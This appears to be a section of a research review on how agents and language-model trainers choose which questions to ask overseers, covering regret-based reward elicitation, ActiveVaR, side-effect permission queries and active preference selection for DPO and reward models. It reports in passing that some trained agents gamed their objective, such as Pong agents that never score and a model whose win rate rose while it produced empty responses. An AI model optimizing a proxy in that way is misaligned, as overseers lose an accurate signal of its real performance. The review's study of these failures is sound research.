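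## What simulated agents gain by asking about the worst case

An agent that plans its own actions can work out which gaps in its knowledge could make its plan go badly wrong and ask about those, whereas a questionnaire designer usually wants to predict what a respondent will choose. Researchers have tested this idea mostly with simulated agents and simulated overseers, whose answers come from a reward function the researchers wrote. Because the researchers know that function, they can measure exactly how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one.

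### Asking about the rewards that drive regret

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier study an agent that knows what its actions do but not how good or bad they are. In a Markov decision process, the standard model for this kind of planning, the agent moves between states and earns a reward for each action. Its policy specifies which action to take in each state. The agent starts with a range of possible rewards for each action in each state.

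The agent chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret. To calculate a policy's maximum regret, it imagines an adversary who picks the rewards, within the known ranges, that make the policy fall furthest short of the best policy under those rewards. In each query, the agent asks the overseer whether the reward for one action in one state is at least some number. People find such numbers hard to judge, and Regan and Boutilier note that the overseer could instead choose between two outcomes, one of them a gamble.

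Their "current solution" rule asks about the state-action pair with the largest value of

width of the reward range × expected number of times a policy takes the action there

The rule uses the agent's policy or the adversary's, whichever gives the larger product, and gives later actions somewhat less weight. Including the adversary's policy matters because the agent may be avoiding an action that the overseer would welcome. For the office assistant, suppose at least one of the two policies includes all the edits and deletions, and neither includes restarting the server.

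| Action | Possible reward | Width | Times taken | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit in one formatting style | −1 to 0 | 1 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Deletion | −10,000 to 50 | 10,050 | 100 | 1,005,000 |
| Server restart | −50,000 to 0 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that always halves the widest range would ask about the server restart, although the answer would change nothing. An agent using the current solution rule asks about deletions instead.

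The rule chooses b less efficiently, because it always asks about the midpoint of the range, here −4,975. If the owner is happy with deletions and the true reward for a deletion is 50, the agent needs eight "yes" answers before the whole range lies above zero. A single question about whether a deletion is better than leaving the file alone would have been enough.

Regan and Boutilier tested the rule on 20 random problems, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The agent found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 queries on average and reduced its maximum regret to zero in fewer than 100. Proving that a policy is optimal takes more queries than finding one, because the agent must rule out every set of rewards under which another policy would be better.

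The agent achieved this without learning most of the rewards. At the end, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width. The rule that halves the widest range left only 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. The agent asked no questions about most of the 1,000 state-action pairs across the 20 problems, and up to eight about a few.

In a second test, the agent divided computing resources between two servers, a problem with 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 queries, which covered only about 12% of the pairs. When the agent instead planned for the lowest possible reward, its questions covered 68%. Planning for the lowest reward leads the agent to ask about states that are bad whatever it does, while regret counts only losses that a different policy would have avoided.

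These results provide little evidence about severe harm. The true rewards all came from one fixed interval, so no action was thousands of times worse than the rest. The method also considers the worst case for what the overseer wants but averages over chance events. If a policy has a 1-in-10,000 chance of taking an action whose range is a million wide, the product is only 100, so the method would ask about formatting before it asked about that action.

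### ActiveVaR and its stopping rule

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use probabilities in place of ranges. Their robot learns by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's rewards from demonstrations of what to do. One demonstration usually fits many rewards. Someone who puts a vase in the center of a table may want it in the center, or may be happy with it anywhere on the table. Their algorithm, ActiveVaR, looks for the situations where a wrong guess would cost most:

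1. Sample many reward functions that fit the demonstrations, with more probable ones appearing more often.
2. Find the best policy for the most probable reward function.
3. For each state, calculate how much that policy would lose under each sampled reward function, compared with the best policy for that function. Take the value-at-risk of these losses, usually at the 95% level.
4. Ask the overseer what to do in the state with the highest value-at-risk, add the answer to the demonstrations and start again.
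5. Stop when the highest value-at-risk falls below a threshold ε.

A developer can set ε as a percentage of the best achievable reward. At 5%, the robot stops asking once it has high confidence that its policy earns within 5% of the best possible reward. Few selection rules include a criterion for when to stop asking, and Brown and colleagues present this criterion as a way for a robot to determine that it can perform a task safely.

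That conclusion is too strong for rare catastrophes, because ActiveVaR relies on value-at-risk, which ignores how bad outcomes are beyond a chosen percentile. For the office assistant, ActiveVaR would ask about formatting, find no remaining risk above its threshold, and stop while the assistant was still deleting files. Conditional value-at-risk would ask about deletions first, but only if the samples included the danger. A 1-in-10,000 possibility is missing from 1,000 random samples about 90% of the time.

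In simulated experiments, a robot moved around 8×8 grids whose squares had 48 random features. ActiveVaR reduced the average loss faster than both random questions and an older method that asks where the robot is least sure which action the person would take. A smaller grid with colored squares shows why. After one question, the older method asked again about a place next to a blue square, although the robot could not avoid blue from anywhere on that side of the grid. ActiveVaR instead asked about a yellow square, where the answer could change the robot's route.

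Brown and colleagues also tried queries in which the overseer marks the good and bad parts of a path the robot has taken. They compared ActiveVaR with ARC, a method that maximizes information gain. ARC reduced the average loss more per query, but it took about 866 seconds to choose each one, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds. Choosing 40 queries would take ARC more than nine hours. ActiveVaR is clearly better when a person is standing in front of the robot, waiting for the next query. A developer whose overseers can do other work between queries might reasonably prefer ARC, since the labeling budget limits the number of answers, not computing time.

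ActiveVaR was only modestly better than random selection in that test. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the grids, which had so many informative features that the robot could learn something from almost any question. When they made informative places rare, ActiveVaR's advantage grew. In one such environment, random selection needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. That reduction is close to the one in Dasgupta's circle example.

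The driving test is harder to interpret because there was no true reward function to compare against. It shows which questions ActiveVaR selects but not whether the answers prevented crashes. The researchers gave initial demonstrations by steering a simulated car along a three-lane highway with a keyboard, and ActiveVaR chose further situations to ask about. With more initial demonstrations, it asked more about unusual situations that the demonstrations had not covered.

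For table setting, Brown and colleagues returned to simulated demonstrations. The robot had to put a vase in the center of a table without placing it on any of four other objects, or, in another task, put a spoon in a bowl among six distracting objects. It considered 50 random arrangements and asked about the one with the highest value-at-risk. Over 100 trials, the robot made smaller placement errors this way than with random questions, and the 95% value-at-risk stayed above the actual worst-case error. But the error was measured as a distance, so a vase 10 cm off center counted the same whether it was standing safely or about to fall.

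### Asking where the mistake happens

ActiveVaR can also identify a real danger but ask about the wrong state, because it measures the loss from a starting state onward, including losses from later decisions. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ondrej Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two decisions in a row. At the first, one action earns 2 and the other loses 2. At the second, one earns 10 and the other loses 10. The agent does not know which action is which.

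A wrong choice reduces the agent's reward by 4 at the first decision and by 20 at the second. If later rewards count in full, the possible loss is 24 for an agent starting at the first decision and 20 for one starting at the second, so ActiveVaR asks about the first decision. An agent that will face both decisions has an expected loss of 12. A correct answer about the first decision reduces this by 2, while one about the second reduces it by 10. Bajgar and colleagues suggest assigning each loss to the state where the agent makes the mistake.

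The study's own method, PAC-EIG, asks for the demonstration expected to reveal most about whether the agent's actions are correct, nearly correct or seriously wrong. In 16 random 8×8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched it. In 16 larger grids with only two possible starting places, a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the agent visits it did much better than ActiveVaR and reached zero regret by the 50th query. The version without the weights did about as well as ActiveVaR. Regan and Boutilier's rule uses a similar weight, so much of the benefit in both studies seems to come from ignoring places the agent will not go.

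### Asking which side effects are allowed

An agent can also avoid estimating how bad each harm is. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the agent's surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it has no instructions about. The agent treats every feature in the last group as forbidden to change until the overseer allows it.

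In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and others require moving a box or opening a door. To find out which permissions could matter, the planner first finds the best plan assuming the overseer allows everything. It then forbids that plan's side effects, finds the next best plan, and continues through the combinations of forbidden side effects. This process identifies the carpet, two boxes and one door as relevant. A third box and another door never appear in a best plan, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them.

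The robot may then ask one query covering a limited number of features, which it chooses by minimax regret. Suppose an office assistant has a slow, safe way to free up disk space and can ask about two side effects:

- Deleting old logs would save 6 hours.
- Deleting old logs and compressing the mail archive would together save 8 hours, but compressing the archive alone would save nothing.
- Moving the shared photos would save 7 hours.

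The assistant can carry out only one of these plans. The fastest plan needs both the logs and the archive, but asking about those two wastes a chance to save 7 hours if the owner forbids deleting logs and would have allowed moving the photos. Asking about the logs and the photos can lose at most 2 hours compared with the best alternative query. That loss occurs when the owner would allow the fastest plan but not moving the photos, and the assistant has to settle for deleting logs. Minimax regret therefore selects the query about the logs and the photos.

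Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated grids with ten carpets each. A simpler method, which builds its query greedily around promising plans, did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. The gap widened when the robot could ask about more, and was largest for four questions with ten relevant carpets. When the robot could ask about almost everything, even random queries worked well.

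In this design, safety does not depend on the quality of the questions. A robot that asks poor questions may take a slow route, but it still makes only permitted changes. With ActiveVaR, by contrast, a poor estimate of the probabilities can lead the robot to stop asking questions and continue with a harmful policy.

### Finding a safe plan or proving there is none

Sometimes the agent starts without a safe plan. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) try to minimize the average number of questions the agent must ask to find one or prove that none exists.

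Suppose an assistant has to move a company's database and has two plans. Both take the website offline for an hour. One also overwrites an old backup, and the other renames some shared folders. The owner allows the outage with probability 0.5 and each of the other two side effects with probability 0.6, all independently.

One natural approach is to pursue the plan most likely to be allowed and ask first about its most likely side effect. Both plans have a probability of 0.3, so the assistant starts with the backup. If the owner allows overwriting it, an answer about the outage settles the matter. If not, the assistant asks about the folders, and then about the outage only if the owner allows renaming them. The average number of questions is

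0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2) = 2.24

Asking about the outage first is better. A refusal rules out both plans at once. After permission, the assistant asks about the backup, and about the folders only if the owner refuses. The average is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7

The answers are almost equally uncertain, at 1 bit for the outage and 0.97 bits for each of the others. The answers differ in value because both plans depend on the outage.

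In larger problems, the planner cannot examine every sequence of questions, so Zhang and colleagues score each question by its progress toward both possible conclusions. To prove that no safe plan exists, the assistant needs at least one forbidden side effect in every plan. To find a safe plan, it needs at least one allowed side effect in every set that could block all the plans. Here those sets are the outage alone, and the backup together with the folders. The outage question scores

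0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75

because permission clears one of the two blocking sets and refusal rules out both plans. The other questions score 0.5 each.

This score can pick a poor first question when one answer is nearly certain. If the owner allows the outage with a probability of 0.9 and each of the others with a probability of 0.1, the outage still scores highest as the first question, and the assistant needs 2.71 questions on average. The average falls to 2.09 if the assistant starts with the backup and, after a refusal, asks about the folders, because this order usually proves quickly that no plan is allowed. A second scoring method finds this order by estimating how many questions will remain after each answer.

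In simulated grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both methods asked nearly as few questions as the best possible sequence. Calculating that sequence took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. The second method came closer to the best sequence than the first and needed only slightly more computing time.

Wrong probabilities would make the agent ask more questions than necessary, but would not make it do anything forbidden. Neither study by Zhang and colleagues reports how often the agent causes harm, because it never does when the list of side effects is complete and the answers are correct. A better test of these methods would measure how often the agent causes harm when the list is incomplete or an answer is wrong.

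### Dangers missing from the hypotheses

An agent can ask only about differences that its model can express. The table-setting robot's reward functions depended on distances to objects and to nine fixed points on the table. If a person wanted the spoon in the bowl only when the bowl was empty, no sampled reward function could represent that wish, and the value-at-risk could fall below the threshold without the robot considering it. In Zhang and colleagues' method, an unlisted side effect is worse than an unknown one, because the agent treats unknown side effects as forbidden but can cause unlisted ones without noticing.

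Designers overlook such features because they think about particular training situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that encounters a new type of terrain, such as lava. A reward function that omits lava may work perfectly until the robot meets some. The paper's method treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted in the training situations. This leaves the robot uncertain about what the designer wants in other situations, so it plans cautiously there.

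*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) adds questions to this approach. In an earlier method, the agent asked all its queries in a single training environment, so it ignored features that appear only in use. In the newer one, the agent asks again in each batch of environments it encounters and plans cautiously while it is still learning. This helps if the agent can detect that something is new. An assistant that sees only file names and sizes can't see a legal hold, so a file under one looks familiar to it.

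### Overseers who make mistakes

Simulated overseers are also more reliable than people. Regan and Boutilier's agent, like the original polyhedral method, cannot recover from a wrong answer. If an overseer gets 1 answer in 50 wrong, 100 queries will produce at least one mistake 87% of the time. In the side-effect studies, the agent immediately treats a mistaken "yes" as permission. ActiveVaR allows for errors, but it assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than trivial ones and that the developer knows how consistent their answers are.

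Real mistakes can be concentrated on particular features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee and watches its distance from a laptop but mostly ignores its distance from people. The demonstrations give the robot a misleading belief about people, and a standard rule uses its first queries to correct that belief.

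The method estimates which features the person taught well. It keeps what the robot learned about those features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that features irrelevant to the task have almost no value. The robot then starts from these corrected beliefs when choosing queries, and each query comes with an explanation of what to look at. In simulations with few queries, the corrected beliefs did up to 30.8% better than standard active selection. In a user study, both the corrected beliefs and the explanations helped the robot recover people's rewards.

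The corrections could make the robot confident in new errors. A language model labels features as irrelevant, and if it mislabels a dangerous one, the robot will have little reason to ask about it. The method also assumes that people who read an explanation ignore every feature it leaves out. An overseer told to focus on the distance to people might well approve a path that passes over a hot stove.

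In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues asked 26 real people to compare the overall results of heart-transplant policies, such as life years gained, survival on the waiting list and the distance that hearts travel. After about 40 adaptive queries per person, the fitted values correctly predicted 75.8% of the answers to ten further random questions. The figure rose to 91.2% when the researchers excused mismatches in which the fitted values of the two options differed by at most 0.1. Most of the errors were therefore on close choices, where a wrong prediction does little harm. None of the comparisons tested whether people would notice a rare disaster.

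### When the options change

An agent can achieve low regret without learning what the overseer values. Zilberstein and colleagues warn that a regret bound for one set of options "does not generally transfer to another". They wanted to learn values that a transplant system could reuse as donor supply and medical practice change, so they aimed for more than a low-regret policy.

Suppose an assistant knows only that losing a company's records would do between 100 and 10,000 units of harm. Its only shortcut would save time worth 10 units but would certainly lose the records. Refusing the shortcut is right anywhere in that range, so the maximum regret is zero and the assistant has no reason to ask how harmful the loss would be. Then it gets a new tool that saves time worth 45 units and has a 1% chance of losing the records. The expected harm from using the tool is between 1 and 100 units, so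 refusing it could forgo a net benefit of up to 44 units, and using it could cause a net loss of up to 55. The assistant now has a reason to ask about the harm, even though what it knows about that harm hasn't changed.

Minimax regret can give a bound that does transfer if the agent considers every possible combination of outcomes. With the list of weights scaled to length 1, Zilberstein and colleagues show that

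maximum regret = ½ × (largest possible distance between the estimated and true weights)²

A maximum regret of 0.00125 then guarantees that the weights are accurate to within 0.05. But the agent must now learn every weight, including those that don't affect its current choices, so it loses the savings in queries that Regan and Boutilier found. In simulations with six objectives, minimax regret needed more queries to learn the weights accurately than the method Zilberstein and colleagues designed for that purpose.

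In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent chooses which of several environments to request a demonstration in, and looks for rewards that work across all of them. The paper proves that the error in those environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n demonstrations, however many environments there are. In other environments, additional error can remain no matter how many demonstrations the agent receives. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn equally transferable rewards.

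Permissions for side effects carry over to new tools more safely than regret bounds do. The assistant can keep treating every unapproved side effect as forbidden, so its old permissions may slow it down but do not commit it to a risky action. This works only if the developer adds the tool's new side effects to the list of those that need approval, and if each permission was meant to hold in combination with the others.

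## Whether selected questions beat random ones in training language models

Simulated agents benefited from choosing their questions partly because they had a list of unknown rewards and could calculate how each one affected their plans. A language model has billions of parameters and no such list, so developers rely on rough signs of what the model hasn't learned. One common sign is disagreement among several reward models trained on the same overseers' answers.

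### Disagreement among reward models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They fitted three reward models, each to a different random resample of the answers so far. To choose questions, they generated about ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had each reward model predict which clip a person would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

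Disagreement between reward models can show whether an average estimate of 50% comes from the models' ignorance or the owner's indifference. Suppose three reward models estimate the chance that the office assistant's owner prefers one action to another. For two similar fonts, all three give 50%, because earlier answers have shown that the owner has no steady preference. For archiving an old folder rather than leaving it in place, they give 5%, 50% and 95%. Both averages are 50%, so utility balance rates the questions equally, but only the answer to the folder question would show which models are wrong. Choosing questions by disagreement still misses confident errors that all the models share.

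Christiano and colleagues compared this rule with random queries, using 700 answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. A program that knew the true reward gave the answers, and they measured the agent's average score. On some tasks, the agent scored lower with queries chosen by disagreement than with random ones. Gleave and Irving (2022) wrote in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that the rule had helped on about three-quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues called it "a crude approximation" and wrote that queries should ideally be chosen by their expected value of information.

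The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal, because the agent later reached situations that no answer covered. Some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so their rallies went on forever. Asking throughout training therefore has an advantage over asking only at the start, even if the questions are picked at random in both cases.

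The benefit of selecting questions also depends on how many are asked. In a simulated running task, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports a score of 41.6 with queries selected by disagreement and 34.2 with random ones when training began with 50 queries. The advantage was smaller with 25 initial queries, which were probably too few to train useful reward models, and with 100, which may have been enough even when chosen at random.

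### From game agents to language models

Gleave and Irving tested question selection on a language model with 417 million parameters, using people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. For each of up to 4,096 answers, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and chose the one that looked most informative. They tried three rules for choosing: take the comparison where the prediction was least confident, take the one where the reward models disagreed most, or pick one reward model at random and take the example it scored highest. None of these rules led to significantly better predictions of people's choices than random selection.

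Gleave and Irving suggest two reasons for this result. People disagree about some pairs of summaries no matter how many answers are collected, so a rule that looks for unconfident predictions wastes queries on those pairs. The reward models were also too alike, because they all started from the same pretrained language model. In a test where Gleave and Irving knew the correct probabilities, the correlation between the models' disagreement and their actual error was at most 0.36. Selection may be more useful than this result indicates, because the program could choose only among existing comparisons.

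A recent system from Google DeepMind has the language model write new responses to compare and does more to keep the reward predictions different. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, which writes 16 responses to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to one reward model predict which response in each pair will be preferred, and the program selects the pair with the most varied predictions as the question to ask. Each small network includes a random part that training never changes, which helps keep their predictions different where answers are scarce. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the selection rule picked "positive" against "Neutral", while the least informative pair was "Positive" against "Positive sentiment".

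With fewer than 20,000 answers, Asghari and colleagues' system matched a standard method that used 200,000. This tenfold reduction doesn't measure the benefit of selection alone, because the standard method collected all its comparisons on responses from the untrained model. The new system also updated both models after every 64 answers and changed the training rule to prevent a common breakdown. A better comparison is with the team's own online version, which chose two of the 16 responses at random to ask about. The team reports large gains from selection here too, but shows them only as a curve. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the answers in place of people, and it also judged the results by average win rate. The projected thousandfold reduction at a million answers is an extrapolation.

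Other studies have found benefits when the goal is a better reward model. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies Fisher information to the last layer of a reward model and reports better results than other selection methods. Its rule favors pairs of responses with moderate differences in reward and can compare responses to different prompts. Zhao and Jun report that their method needs fewer labels than existing methods on real preference datasets. Such methods approximate a deep network by a simpler model near its current estimate, and Liu and colleagues warn that nobody has fully studied how good that approximation is.

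### Little gain over random pairs

The clearest negative result concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs of responses with pairs chosen by an active selection method adapted from William Muldrew and colleagues (2024). Each language model generated its own candidate responses throughout training. The active method first picks prompts for which the model's responses have low probability on average, a sign that the model is unsure what to write. Among those, it picks the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, which measures how much more training has raised the probability of one response than that of the other.

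The experiments used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Other models acted as judges and supplied all the new answers. The judges included DeBERTa, a weak reward model; Skywork, a stronger one; Beaver, one trained for safety; and three versions of GPT-5. There were three training runs per method in each setting. The outcomes were the win rate against the starting model, as scored by the judge, and the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

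Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of dataset, model and judge. The table shows some of the extremes.

| Dataset, model and judge | Win rate: random | Win rate: active | Benchmark change: random | Benchmark change: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 points | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
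| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| General, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| General, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of querying and training, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time is a good reason to avoid active selection when another model answers the queries, but it hardly matters when people do. If a person takes five minutes per comparison, as Gleave and Irving assume, 64 comparisons take more than five hours, and active selection adds about three minutes. The lack of any consistent gain is a stronger objection than the added computing time.

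The first two rows show where active selection helped. With random pairs, Gemma-2B sometimes lost much of its general ability, and Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce such collapses in fragile models. Their full results make this look less certain. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six settings with random pairs and in three with active selection. In each of these settings, the average and spread are consistent with one of the three runs collapsing. If so, six of 81 runs would have collapsed with random pairs and three of 81 with active selection, a difference that could easily be chance. All three collapses with active selection would have been on the general dataset, where random selection also had three.

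These collapses are severe training failures, which differ from a trained model taking a rare harmful action. They also show how badly an average preference score can mislead. In one example with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the model gradually stopped answering. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, even though the win rate had risen above 70%.

### Choosing pairs with a large quality gap

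*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences between selection rules. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families wrote responses, and a reward model estimated each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule then picked two responses for a large language model to judge. The researchers used the resulting comparisons to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a new reward model.

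Melikidze and colleagues' own two rules look for pairs of responses with a large expected quality gap, the opposite of utility balance. DRTS draws two plausible sets of quality scores and pairs the best response from one with the worst from the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair whose gap would be largest under optimistic assumptions. The table gives gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers treat differences as noise if they are below 0.008 in the first results column or below 0.02 in the second.

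| Rule for choosing the pair | Fine-tuned model, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One likely best, one likely worst (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large Qwen model over a small one (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

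Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better model than fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones. The benchmarks covered mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general preference, so they measured average quality. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random selection came from the general-preference test.

Oh and colleagues also chose pairs with large gaps, so a taste for large gaps cannot by itself explain why one group found big gains and the other didn't. What seems to matter is whose estimate of the gap the rule uses. Let m be the gap in implicit reward between the preferred response and the rejected one, according to the language model in training. DPO weights the lesson from that comparison by

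1 / (1 + exp(m))

If m is 0, the weight is 0.5. It falls to 0.018 if the model already favors the preferred response by 4, and rises to 0.982 if the model favors the other response by 4. Training on pairs with a large implicit gap therefore changes the model a lot when it is confidently wrong but very little when it is confidently right. Melikidze and colleagues estimated the gap with a separate reward model and trained the language model only after collecting the data. At the start of that training, m was 0 for every pair, so even comparisons with predictable answers had a substantial effect.

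An experiment with a different selection rule fits this explanation. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used the Muldrew method as one of its baselines. On Llama-2, the method did well in the first round and then fell below random selection. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its use of reward gaps. In their account, a large gap early on is often a mistake that an answer can correct, but as the model improves, more of the large gaps are right and the answers add little.

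Variation in the quality of candidate responses may also matter. Thirty models of very different sizes produce some excellent and some terrible responses for a selection rule to pair. In the study by Oh and colleagues, one small model wrote all the candidates for a prompt, so few pairs may have differed greatly in quality. The choice of baseline explains much of Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving, but not the positive results of Melikidze and colleagues or Lin and colleagues, who both compared their rules with random selection in the same training process.

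A method's name is a poor guide to what it selects. Oh et al. and Lin et al. both describe the Muldrew method as favoring large differences in estimated reward. *CoAct* (2026) also uses it as a baseline, but describes it as selecting the pairs whose order the model is least certain about. Results for "active preference learning" in two papers may therefore concern nearly opposite rules.

### Good training examples and good questions

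DeltaQwen had the best average result for fine-tuning even though it makes no queries, which complicates the case for asking questions at all. It always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. A pair with a large quality gap can therefore be an excellent training example even when it is easy to predict which response is better.

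Skipping the question, as DeltaQwen does, produced much worse reward models than random selection, presumably because always comparing the same two models reveals little about other differences between responses. Asking about the most uncertain comparison produced slightly better reward models than random selection, though the difference was within the noise, and it did clearly worse for fine-tuning. This may be why selecting by uncertainty could help Asghari and colleagues and Shen and colleagues, who used the answers to train a reward model, but often did not help in DPO experiments.

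The preference for large gaps may also depend on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues found that random pairs did remarkably well with two alternatives to DPO, but only on large datasets. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) proposes a training method that accounts for each pair's difficulty and makes better use of close comparisons. An overseer worried about a particular close call shouldn't leave it out just because ordinary DPO learns poorly from such pairs.

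Lin and colleagues' own method calculates the direction in which each comparison would push the language model's parameters, then picks the comparison whose direction earlier ones have covered least, regardless of the size of the gap. This resembles the way D-optimality spreads questions across features, except that the features come from the model. To make the calculation feasible, the method compresses each direction to 8,192 numbers. It also scales all directions to the same length, because otherwise short responses would dominate the selection.

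In each round the program generated 3,000 pairs and selected 50. The selected comparisons led to higher average reward than random ones across three models (two to seven billion parameters) and two datasets, covering summaries and long answers, although in one setting the gap had nearly closed by the last round. Good selection has more room to help when only 50 comparisons are judged per round. Reward models trained on human judgments both judged the comparisons and scored the final responses. A method can do well on such a test by quickly learning the quirks of one reward model, which real overseers might not share.

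### Experiments with people's answers

The positive results above depend mostly on models acting as overseers, and experiments with people's answers have been less encouraging. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several selection methods on simulated control tasks, then repeated the comparison with preference labels from crowd workers. With these labels, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random queries, and none predicted the workers' preferences well.

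*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok, using labels from both people and language models. On a measure of performance over the whole course of labeling, four active selection rules scored within 0.04 of random selection and were neither consistently better nor consistently worse. This was true of both kinds of label, so human inconsistency can't fully explain why active selection had no consistent advantage.

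For that task, buying more labels worked better than carefully choosing which comments to label. A language model labeled 25,000 comments for $29, while 530 actively selected human labels cost $44. Classifiers trained on the language model's labels were clearly better than those trained on the human labels for three of the four base models tested, and about equal for the fourth. But a single labeling model can repeat the same mistake across all 25,000 labels, and a good average score can hide that mistake if it concerns something rare.

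Du and colleagues found that selecting questions can halve policy regret with almost no change in accuracy. So although selection did little to improve prediction in the studies with people's answers, it could still have improved decisions.

### Asking when a model's own belief misleads it

Another way to ask fewer questions is to let a model label most of its own training examples and ask only about the rest. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied self-labeling with mathematics problems. The model solves each problem several times, and training rewards the most common answer as if it were correct. Accuracy improves at first and then collapses, because the model becomes more confident in its wrong answers. Leaving the wrong labels out of training prevents the collapse.

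Their measure of a question's value is how much the correct answer would change the training signal. Each response gets a score above or below the group's average, and the measure is the distance between the scores under the model's label and under the correct one. Suppose five of eight attempts give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 9:

- If 12 is correct, the distance is 0 and asking changes nothing.
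- If none of the answers is correct, the distance is about 2.8.
- If 15 is correct, the distance is about 5.3, because training would otherwise punish the two right attempts and reward five wrong ones.

The developer can't calculate this distance before asking. The proposed method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to predict the distance from the model's internal state, the length of its responses and how much its answers agree. CARE keeps the model's own label where it looks reliable, asks about problems where a correction would matter most, and discards the rest. The experiments used stored correct answers instead of overseers, and each selection method could use them for 20% of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

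| Qwen3 model | No correct answers | Random 20% | Most varied answers | Largest true distance | CARE | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 23.2% | 22.9% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4 billion | 32.0% | 32.2% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 8 billion | 36.5% | 35.5% | 36.9% | 39.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Choosing questions where the model's answers varied most again worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing questions where the true distance was largest helped the two bigger models by three to four percentage points. The choice of questions can therefore matter when it is based on which errors do the most damage, but in practice that information isn't available in advance.

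Only part of CARE's larger advantage comes from asking better questions. CARE also discarded many unreliable labels, while the other selection methods kept them all. When Wang and colleagues trained models only on the correct answers the other methods had acquired, those methods improved, though CARE still beat most of them. A developer with few answers may therefore gain as much from discarding unreliable labels as from choosing questions carefully.

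CARE approximates the value of information better than rules based on uncertainty do, and it can direct a query to a confident error. But it measures damage to the training signal for a mathematics problem, where every wrong answer is equally bad. To use it for the office assistant, a developer would have to add a measure of how harmful each mistake is.

### No test of selection by severe harm

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to choose queries for training a language model by how much severe harm the answers would prevent. The experiments above choose queries by uncertainty, variety, expected quality gap or effect on training. They measure average quality or, at the most severe, the collapse of a training run.

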